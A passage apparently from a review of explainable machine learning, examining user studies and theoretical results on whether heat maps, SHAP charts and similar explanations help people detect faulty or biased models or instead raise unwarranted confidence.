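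Participants judged models that classify dog breeds, using either one of three kinds of explanation or predictions alone. SmoothGrad produced heat maps. TCAV produced scores for concepts, such as floppy ears, that had been chosen in advance and defined with sample images. The third method ranked the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives participants' median rating, from 1 to 5, of whether they would recommend the model for deployment.

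| Display | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This study covers all four conditions of the ideal experiment, although it used image models and only some of its participants were practitioners. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated both models 4. People shown SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3, so these explanations reduced unwarranted confidence in the faulty model without lowering confidence in the sound one. People shown the training images rated both models 3, so the images seem only to have made them more cautious.

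Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless call all the methods ineffective when participants get no warning, because a participant who gives a 3, the middle of the scale, has not rejected the model. That standard makes sense for deployment, where somebody has to decide whether to use the model. But the median ratings were no higher with explanations than with predictions alone.

That comparison rests on a one-point difference between medians, which a few changed answers can produce. The researchers marked the ratings of the faulty model as statistically significant for all three methods. But they also marked the ratings of the sound model as significant for SmoothGrad and TCAV, even though the median was the same as with predictions alone, so it is hard to know how large the differences were or even the direction of some. They asked participants for their reasons but did not report how many gave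 each one.

Among participants who received a warning, only those with TCAV rejected the faulty model. They also rated the sound model 3, one point lower than TCAV users without a warning did. TCAV users rated the two models one point apart with or without the warning, so it seems to have made them more suspicious of both models rather than better at telling them apart. The warning did not help participants who saw only predictions, who rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

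### What a display needs from its reader

Adebayo and colleagues' calculations help to explain the weak results for heat maps. They compared the maps of faulty models, trained on X-rays of children's hands, with an ideal map that marked only the spurious signal. The similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 for a hospital tag, depending on the method, but only between 0.13 and 0.21 for a blurred background. A careful reader could find the tag on such a map but would be very unlikely to find the blur.

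Even the tag can expose the fault only if someone looks at an X-ray that has one. An engineer who doesn't suspect tags has no reason to look for those X-rays, and TCAV scores a tag only if somebody decides to test it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues from a numerical score that some explanations may detect spurious signals that nobody suspected. Even if the explanations do contain that evidence, people would still have to recognise it, which they failed to do with the Integrated Gradients maps.

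Explanations can also raise false alarms by highlighting features the model doesn't use. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged X-rays to models that ignored the tag, the heat maps still resembled the ideal map, with a similarity between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model uses it. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly concludes, from experiments with watermarks and image lightness, that explanations follow how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. The students in the husky test were right to blame the snow, but they might also have blamed it if the explanation of a sound classifier had highlighted it.

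Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a tag can check without any map, by pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers did this to establish which models were faulty. For the census model, the equivalent test is to change a person's age from 38 to 39 and see how far the prediction falls. So displays are most reliable for faults that a data scientist could test directly. They would add something to such tests by leading readers to suspect a fault they had not already suspected, as LIME seems to have done for up to half of the students.

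Looking closely at examples can also raise suspicions. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) planted biases in artificial images and asked 240 people to identify which attributes a model relied on. Simply comparing various images with the model's predictions for them worked better than concept-based explanations and about as well as counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to alter the prediction. The counterfactuals did help people identify some attributes more accurately. Studying the photographs might likewise explain some of the improvement in the husky test.

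### Debugging studies since 2022

Participants in these experiments mostly judged a fixed set of displays. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, instead studied how practitioners might use explanations to look for faults in image models. They found that practitioners need several kinds of explanation, both visual and textual, and would combine them with queries and exploration in no standard order. They recommend interactive interfaces that guide the user. Interactivity alone did not help in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 trial.

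Spurious signals remain difficult to find, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an urgent need for methods that detect them and limit their effects. Many recent studies begin with a person who is already looking for a fault, so they skip the step of deciding whether the model is faulty. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, computer science graduate students marked which of a model's concepts were spurious, in six sessions of four tasks each. These models base their predictions on concepts that people can inspect, so removing a bad concept and retraining is a practical repair. But the students were told to look for spurious concepts, which is a stronger hint than data scientists usually get.

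*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) found the largest recent benefit from explanations. It tested them on coding agents, which are language-model systems that write and run software. Each participant received three failed runs: one with only the raw record, one with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one with the researchers' own system.

| Found the root cause | Technical users | Non-technical users |
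|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 42% | 18% |
| General language model's explanation | 68% | 52% |
| Researchers' system | 89% | 76% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers were testing their own product. Their system supplied a written diagnosis and recommended repairs as well as a visualization, so participants may have simply accepted the diagnosis. That is useful if the diagnosis is right, but the result doesn't show what they would do with a wrong one. Participants also knew from the start that the agent had failed, a warning that a data scientist with a corrupted model and 90 per cent test accuracy has not had.

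*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) adapts Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 framework to reinforcement learning agents. It scores explanation methods by whether they help repair a malfunctioning agent, which is less ambiguous than a rating of 3 out of 5. The set-up follows benchmarks in which language models, rather than people, carry out engineering tasks. It can show that an explanation contains useful information, but measuring the effect on data scientists' confidence would still require a study of data scientists. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have run the full four-group comparison with practitioners and charts of tabular data.

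## Experiments with the general public, and whether they apply to data scientists

Recruiting data scientists is slow and expensive, which is probably one reason why the four-group comparison is still missing. Researchers can recruit members of the public much more easily, through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk that pay people for short online tasks. With hundreds or thousands of participants, a researcher can keep the model and its predictions the same for everybody and change only the explanation. But these participants don't build models, and most of them decide how to use a model's individual predictions, whereas a data scientist decides whether the model should go into service.

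### Irrelevant charts and a discriminatory model

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) directly tested whether extra information makes people trust a bad model. Correll, Havens and Nourani took records of 20,000 candidates for the bar exam, which qualifies people to practise law in the United States, and built a deliberately crude model. It predicts that every candidate who identifies as a Black man will fail and that everybody else will pass. The model is 93.7 per cent accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate, because 94.8 per cent of the candidates passed.

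Participants looked at eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three displays.

| Display | People | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28 | Where the model came from, the candidate's profile and the model's prediction |
| Model | 27 | All of the above, plus accuracy statistics |
| Everything | 28 | All of the above, plus histograms of the candidate's scores and profiles of three similar candidates |

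The added information was accurate but almost useless for judging whether the model was fair. The researchers deliberately left out any ranking of the features, which would have immediately shown that the model was unfair. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so they didn't reveal that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

Correll and colleagues call this material "trust junk". They take the term from Wall and colleagues' work on trust in visualizations of AI, where it means visualizations that have no meaningful connection with the model or data and serve only to increase trust. The charts in this experiment fit that definition loosely, because their data were real. The looser sense is more useful here, since interpretability tools' charts are usually accurate too.

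People who saw everything agreed with the model about 82.6 per cent of the candidates, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. The trust ratings are better evidence of unwarranted confidence, because the model is right about most candidates and agreeing with it can be correct. The average trust score was 16.8 with the baseline display, 20.1 with the accuracy statistics and 25.3 with everything. The test statistics imply that the display accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in agreement and 11 per cent in trust. These effects are fairly large, but the estimates are rough because there were only 83 participants.

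The evidence on fairness is weaker. Participants rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 out of 7 with the baseline display and 4.8 with each of the other displays. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. The result for race has a p-value of 0.035, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four questions. The written answers show a similar pattern. Of the 28 people with the baseline display, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in the other groups. No participant worked out exactly what the model was doing.

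The experiment includes groups C and D of the ideal experiment, and group D was more confident, as critics of the plots would predict. But the researchers chose charts that did not show the fault. A standard global explanation of this model would have shown two bars, for race and gender, and many participants might have rejected the model if they had seen it. The result therefore shows that irrelevant charts can raise confidence in a bad model, but not that interpretability tools do so in ordinary use.

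### Reading more into a chart than it shows

People can draw unsupported conclusions even from a relevant chart. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with 200 people in the United Kingdom. The participants read about a home healthcare system that used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, to predict whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw four explanations of either a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, or a decision tree, which follows a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers chose these models because they are simple enough to explain exactly, so inaccurate explanations couldn't be the cause of any misreading.

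For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them.

| Explanation | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of feature importance | How much the model relied on each measurement overall | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk |
| Decision surface, a map of predictions | How one person's prediction changes when two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed | Whether those two matter more than the other five |
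| Counterfactual, in a sentence | A small change that would reverse one person's prediction | How important the changed measurements are |

The fourth explanation was the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a diagram of the tree.

The bar chart didn't show the direction of an effect, which is easy to overlook. For the logistic regression, the length of a bar came from the size of the weight without its sign, so a measurement that raises the risk and one that lowers it by the same amount would get identical bars. Participants had to judge the statement that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes, and the right answer was that they couldn't tell. SHAP's basic global chart also ignores sign, so a data scientist could overlook the missing direction there too.

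People understood the bar chart and the decision surface best of the explanations, but these were also the two they most often misread by adding information that wasn't there. When the explanation contained enough information to judge a statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly. When it didn't, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who recognised that there wasn't one.

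This reversal limits what we can conclude from the scrambled-plot survey by Kaur and colleagues, in which confidence tracked accuracy. All the answers to the survey's questions were on the charts, so we can't learn from it whether data scientists' confidence also tracks accuracy when a chart leaves something out.

Xuan and colleagues argue that explanations that are easy to understand are more misleading because people pay less attention to the explanations' limits. They connect this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something much more deeply than they do.

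The scoring allows another explanation. "Cannot infer" was always the right answer when the information was missing, but a person who was completely lost would also choose it. Someone baffled by an equation could pick it for both statements, and would then count as having misunderstood the equation but grasped its limits. This would make difficult explanations look less misleading than they are, and would also explain why people who chose that answer were less confident. Prior knowledge could have contributed too, since many people know that a high body mass index goes with diabetes and might have agreed with the statement without consulting the bars. The finding that people confidently over-read accurate charts is therefore more secure than the finding that they over-read the easy ones most.

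### Transparent models and missed mistakes

One argument for glass-box models is that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some saw those numbers, and others saw only which features the model used and what it predicted. The model used either two features or eight. The researchers picked apartments for which both versions gave almost the same predictions, so that differences in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

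The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which worked well for ordinary apartments. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms so that the model would make an obvious mistake. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that in a one-bedroom home. People who saw the model's workings had the information to work out why the price was too high.

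In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings corrected its price less than people who could not. The same happened in the second and fourth experiments. Based on the published statistics, the gap was about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, for which the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

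Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. But in the first two experiments, participants had guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. People who could see the workings guessed more accurately, so they may have fixed on a price that was too high. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the gap remained, which makes distraction the better explanation. The gap essentially disappeared when people saw a warning in red about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. There was also no gap in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model.

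The effect on confidence was much less consistent. In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the opaque eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The second experiment found no significant difference. People did not follow the transparent model more closely on ordinary apartments in either experiment, even though copying its predictions exactly would have served them better. They did rely on it too much when it was badly wrong. Transparency can therefore make people miss a mistake without making them more confident in the model.

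### Accepting good and bad advice alike

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied how explanations affect people who receive advice from an AI. Across three tasks, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. This gave people a reason to think about each suggestion, because they could not get the best results by always copying the AI or always ignoring it.

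Explanations, such as highlighting the words that most influenced the AI, made people more likely to accept its suggestions whether they were right or wrong, so people were often more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence.

Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier experiments in which explanations had made people more accurate. They found none in which people working with the AI did better than the AI alone. In one experiment, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1 per cent of the time by themselves and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 87.0 per cent. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its suggestions will improve their results.

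Suppose there are two possible answers and an explanation raises acceptance by 10 percentage points for right and wrong suggestions alike. If the AI is right a fraction $q$ of the time, the change in a person's accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$10q - 10(1-q)$$

People can become more accurate by accepting more of an AI's suggestions, even if they are no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They gain when they accept a right suggestion they would have rejected, and lose when they accept a wrong one. If they accept an extra 10 in every 100 suggestions, regardless of quality, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points when the AI is right 87 per cent of the time, by 2 points when it is right 60 per cent of the time, and not at all when it is right half the time. An experiment that measures only overall accuracy could therefore make more acceptance look like better judgement.

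### Choosing the better of two models

Judging a model, as data scientists have to do, is only loosely related to accepting or rejecting its individual predictions. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave members of the public a task closer to a data scientist's work. They asked 796 people from Mechanical Turk which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately in the real world. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. They tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. A data scientist could easily encounter this problem, since companies often use a model somewhere other than where they collected its data.

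Each participant compared ten pairs of bar charts of feature importance. Some saw SHAP values for a complex model, others saw the weights of a simple linear model (ridge or lasso), and a placebo group saw random numbers. Half of the participants saw models with 19 numeric features, and the rest saw models with eight additional features, most of them categorical.

| Bars on the chart | Correct overall | Correct, 19 features | Correct, 27 features |
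|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |

With 27 features, people who saw the random bars did better than chance, even though the bars contained no information. Dinu and colleagues think these participants may have ignored the instructions and picked whichever model had the smaller error on the example they were shown. That shortcut gives the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which closely matches their results.

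Compared with the placebo, SHAP charts helped people choose the better model about 3 percentage points more often with the smaller set of features and 9 points more often with the larger. The simple linear models did not help overall. These mixed results count against the claim that such charts generally worsen people's judgements of models. Even so, people with SHAP charts still chose the worse model in nearly four comparisons out of ten.

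### Whether training makes a difference

Data scientists would have little to worry about if these effects came only from ignorance. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people from Mechanical Turk who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots all used the same algorithm and made the same moves, but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one just announced each move, and one displayed a row of unlabelled Q-values, which are the algorithm's numerical estimates of how good each possible move is.

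Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable their explanations were. The robot that gave reasons did best overall. The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they ranked it as more intelligent. People without an AI background had no clear preference between the robots on intelligence, and ranked the one that announced its moves above the one with numbers on the other four qualities. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank were about twice those of the people without an AI background.

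Both groups overrated the numbers, though for different reasons. Some people without an AI background thought that anything so hard to understand must be intelligent. The students assumed that an algorithm had produced the numbers, and that the numbers would help them find out what had gone wrong when the robot failed. They were partly right, because labelled Q-values do show an engineer which move the robot rated highest, although not why. But most of the students did not know what the numbers were, and they had no grounds for thinking one robot more intelligent than another. Their reasoning resembles that of the practitioner who assumed that a popular tool must show SHAP values for a reason.

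Ehsan and colleagues suggest that their findings could help explain why data scientists over-trust SHAP. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their study can't confirm it. Unlabelled numbers are much harder to read than a SHAP chart, and students partway through a degree are not practitioners. The two groups came from different places, so they may have differed in more than their knowledge of AI. The rankings also show only which robot people preferred, since a person who distrusted all three still had to put one first.

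A smaller study, *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020), included some working data scientists. It analysed ratings from 38 people who had tried software that builds models automatically. Those who did better on tests of numeracy, and on a test of resisting a tempting wrong answer, said they could make more sense of the results. Self-reported data science expertise did not predict this. Because the participants rated their own understanding, the study doesn't show who read the output correctly, and 38 people are too few to rule out a benefit from expertise.

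Training should protect data scientists from at least some trust junk. They learn to compare a model's accuracy with the simplest alternative, and doing so for the bar exam model would show that it was less accurate than predicting that everyone passes. They could also change a candidate's race and see the prediction flip, which Correll and colleagues' participants could not do. But not every data scientist makes these checks. In the 2024 trial by Kaur and colleagues, practitioners with ready-made charts were more confident than those without them that faulty data had no errors. This effect was in the same direction as the one found with the public.

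Over-reading a chart seems to depend much less on a lack of training. About half of the practitioners in the scrambled-plot survey misunderstood what the main axis measured. They knew far more about machine learning than the public does, but that isn't enough to know what a particular chart leaves out.

The findings on advice are the hardest to apply to data scientists, because approving a model is one decision about thousands of predictions. The limited evidence on experience, mainly from the income-guessing study by Khadar and colleagues, does not suggest that it helps much.

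Whether a transparent model helps or distracts people probably depends more on their goal than on their training. Participants in the apartment experiments were trying to price one home after another, and the model's workings distracted them from an odd floor plan. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted to make the same model fail. They saw that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, realised that it would overprice a small apartment with too many bathrooms, and designed such an apartment. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A data scientist trying to break a model can use its workings in the same way, but one who only wants to finish an analysis is more like the participants.

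## Convincing displays that do not reflect what the model learned

A data scientist who reads a chart correctly and looks hard for flaws in the model can still end up overconfident if the chart doesn't reflect what the model learned. Researchers can test for this problem without human participants, either by scrambling a model and checking whether its display changes, or by building models that behave differently and checking whether their displays look the same. These tests show that a display can mislead even a careful reader, but they can't show how often displays mislead people at work, because nobody in them reads a chart and makes a decision.

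### Two features with the same information

The census data in Kaur and colleagues' experiments recorded education twice. Such overlap is common in real data, and it makes the length of a bar a poor guide to how much a feature matters. In an invented dataset, E is a person's level of education and Y is their years of schooling. Both are scaled to average 0, and they are equal for everyone. The table gives four formulas that a model might learn for the log-odds of a high income, with the SHAP values for a person whose E and Y are both 1.

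| Formula | SHAP value of E | SHAP value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2E | 2 | 0 |
| E + Y | 1 | 1 |
| 2Y | 0 | 2 |
| 5E − 3Y | 5 | −3 |

All four models make the same prediction as one another for each person in the data, so no accuracy test on those data can distinguish them. Which model a data scientist gets may depend on the training algorithm or a random seed.

The accident also affects the ranking of features. Suppose age has a bar of 1.5 in every case, and everybody's E is either 1 or −1, so that the bars on a global chart have the sizes in the table. Under the first formula, education ranks first with a bar of 2. Under the second, age ranks first, followed by two education bars of 1. Someone could read the second chart correctly and still wrongly conclude that age matters more than education.

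Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, notes that SHAP's general-purpose approximations assume independent features. The table uses the same assumption, and the resulting charts depend on an accident of training. If the calculation instead averages only over people who share the known feature's value, E reveals Y exactly, so either feature alone produces the full prediction of 2. The feature that enters first gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1 over both orders. All four models then get identical charts, including the one that ignores Y, so the charts don't show which column a model uses.

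The problem is more serious when one of the features is sensitive. Suppose a dataset has one column for sex and another for whether the person is a husband or a wife. A model that uses only the second column can treat married men and women differently and still have a bar of zero for sex. The bar is correct, but it is not evidence of equal treatment, and training in SHAP would not prevent a data scientist from reading it that way.

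*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of features can't be faithful, stable and complete when several models fit the data about equally well but rely on different features, a situation statisticians call the Rashomon property. Suppose one model relies more on E and another more on Y. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave E and Y unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

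The paper also calculates how uneven the credit given to two correlated features can become. For gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes LightGBM and XGBoost, it derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. The ratio is about 1.3 when the correlation is 0.5 and about 5.3 when it is 0.9, although the paper adds a correction factor to bring the formula closer to its experiments. For the lasso, a linear model that tends to drop redundant features, the ratio is infinite. A computer has checked the proof, which is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises. Data scientists still have to find out whether equally good models of their own data disagree, for instance by retraining with several random seeds.

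### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Two explanation methods can rank the same model's features differently because they measure different things. A hypothetical lending model adds 0.3 to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of savings, up to a limit of $10,000, and 0.2 for every year in their current job. One applicant has $20,000 in savings and has been in the job for five years, so savings add 3.0 and time in the job adds 1.0. Across all applicants, savings add an average of 2.5 and time in the job adds an average of 2.0.

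| What the method measures | Savings | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small increase (Gradient) | 0 | +0.2 |
| Difference from somebody with no savings and a new job (Integrated Gradients, starting from zero) | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Difference from the average applicant (SHAP) | +0.5 | −1.0 |

More savings wouldn't help this applicant, so the gradient is zero, but savings are still the main reason the score is above zero. The job counts in the applicant's favour in the second row and against them in the third, because five years is better than none but worse than average. All three rows are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which comparison a chart makes could draw opposite conclusions from two of them.

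Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They considered methods to disagree when they gave different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs.

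One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same model's prediction for a refused loan. In one, a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted against the refusal. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second, so this person's confidence depended on which method had produced the chart.

Krishna and colleagues then measured how often six popular methods disagreed. One of their datasets described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, such as age, race and number of previous crimes. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The pattern fits the lending example. Gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure the effect of small changes, agreed closely with each other. Integrated Gradients agreed closely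 with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but these two methods agreed poorly with the first two.

The disagreement was worse on text, where every word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. On images, the rankings from LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both divided the picture into the same patches. But two methods can agree and both be wrong. In the earlier example of a classifier that responds to a sepia tint, SHAP would give the chair and the wall 0.40 each, as LIME does, and both would miss the tint.

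### How practitioners chose between explanations

To see how people settle these disagreements, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 people, about half academics and half data scientists or engineers in industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the model of defendants and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose the version of SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's value in 7 per cent.

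Their reasons mostly had little to do with the model. About a third concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had come out. In another 23 per cent, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and in 32 per cent, that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Intuition is useful when it makes somebody suspicious, as when one participant noticed that an explanation gave weight only to age and race and wondered whether the data were biased. But somebody who chooses between two charts by intuition will tend to discard the one that shows something unexpected, which may be the only one that shows a fault.

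The paper's introduction emphasises that 86 per cent of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb for resolving disagreements or no way of resolving them. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five didn't know what to do. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. Fourteen participants are far too few to estimate how common these habits are, though their answers fit the earlier remarks by practitioners who trusted SHAP because it was popular.

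*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. This would spare data scientists from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but it would also remove a warning. A data scientist who sees two conflicting charts at least knows that a single chart doesn't fully explain the model.

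### What a single SHAP value cannot reveal

Data scientists often want to know what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant or whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values can fail to answer such questions any better than guessing.

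Three invented models show why. Each predicts the probability of loan approval from income alone, and the applicant earns $40,000. With only one feature, its SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction.

| Model | Prediction at $39,000 | At $40,000 | At $41,000 | Average over all applicants | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
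| C | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Models A and B have the same SHAP values, but earning a little more would help under A and hurt under B. Models A and C respond identically to a small raise, but their SHAP values have opposite signs. These mismatches arise because a SHAP value depends on the model's average prediction, which depends on how the model treats people with very different incomes. Any rule for turning SHAP values into advice produces the same advice for A and B, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

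The theorem covers every method that has two properties. First, the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average or baseline output. Second, if a model adds up separate curves, one for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the person's value and the comparison group includes values outside the range the question is about. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to do anything within that range and follow different straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. If the data scientist knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and SHAP gives the right answer.

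Under these assumptions, no rule based on the contributions for one person can guarantee a better trade-off between missed cases and false alarms than a coin toss. Because the guarantee has to hold for every possible model, including awkward ones like model B, the theorem doesn't mean that SHAP values are wrong half the time on the models people build. It also doesn't rule out learning more from many people's values at once. A dependence plot for any of the three models above would show whether the curve rises or falls at $40,000, just as it shows the spike at age 38.

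Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary models, training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether contributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. Simpler methods based on small changes, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The experiments did not include tree-based models like LightGBM. These models predict in steps, so the theorem as stated does not cover them either, but they could still behave like models A and B.

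Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the direct test described earlier, changing a feature and running the model again. They calculate how many runs are enough to detect whether the output moves by more than 1 per cent when features change by 5 per cent, assuming a limit on how steeply the model can respond. By their formula, five runs would catch over 90 per cent of cases for one feature, even in the worst case. Ten features together take about 20,000 runs, because the number of combinations grows so fast. The test therefore works well for checking a suspicion about one feature, but badly for exploring a model without one.

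The mathematics shows that some questions need a different tool, but a data scientist who asks only how one prediction differs from the average gets exactly that from SHAP. The mathematics therefore doesn't support Galinkin's more general conclusion that adopting current explanation methods may be worse than not using them.

### Maps that survive random weights

For images, a display can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), before their tests of debugging with people. Saliency maps are the heat maps described earlier. The check has four steps:

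1. Draw the map for a trained network and one photograph.
2. Replace the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones, and keep its structure the same.
3. Draw the map again for the same photograph with the same method.
4. Compare the two maps.

A 2018 study found that saliency maps can still look plausible when the trained network is replaced with a random one, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that reviews this kind of failure. The random network can't recognise anything, so if its maps look like the trained network's, the resemblance can't come from what the trained network learned.

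A small invented example shows how that can happen. A network takes a strip of six pixels as input, three of them bright, and adds up each pixel's brightness times a weight. The map shows the absolute value of each pixel's brightness times its gradient, which here is just the weight.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
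| Map of the trained network | 0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random weight | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Map of the random network | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps highlight only the bright pixels, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. If those pixels form a handwritten digit, both maps show the digit, and a reader will probably think the network relies on the right pixels. But the trained network would also respond strongly if pixel 1 or pixel 5 lit up, and its map can't show this. The numbers in the two maps differ, so it is worth comparing them by calculation as well as by eye.

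A map that hardly changes in this check is poor evidence about what the network learned. A large change shows that the map depends on the weights in some way, but the map may still highlight the wrong thing.

Maps can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers altered images so that the map changed drastically while the prediction stayed the same. Someone could exploit this to make a model look reasonable. Galinkin's review describes models built to produce pleasing explanations that reveal nothing about how the models work.

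### One unit with two apparent meanings

Researchers often try to find out what a single unit in a language model responds to by collecting the sentences in a dataset that activate it most and looking for what those sentences have in common. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for one unit in BERT, a widely used language model, suggested one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. They called this an interpretability illusion.

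Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 for sentences about the dates of battles, 8 for questions about money, and about 2 for everything else. One researcher looks at the 20 sentences in an encyclopaedia that activate the unit most, finds that they are all about battles, and labels it a unit for military history. Another does the same with questions from a consumer website, where none are about battles, and labels it a unit for money because the top 20 are all about money. Each researcher has correctly read a clear and consistent list, and has no reason to doubt the label.

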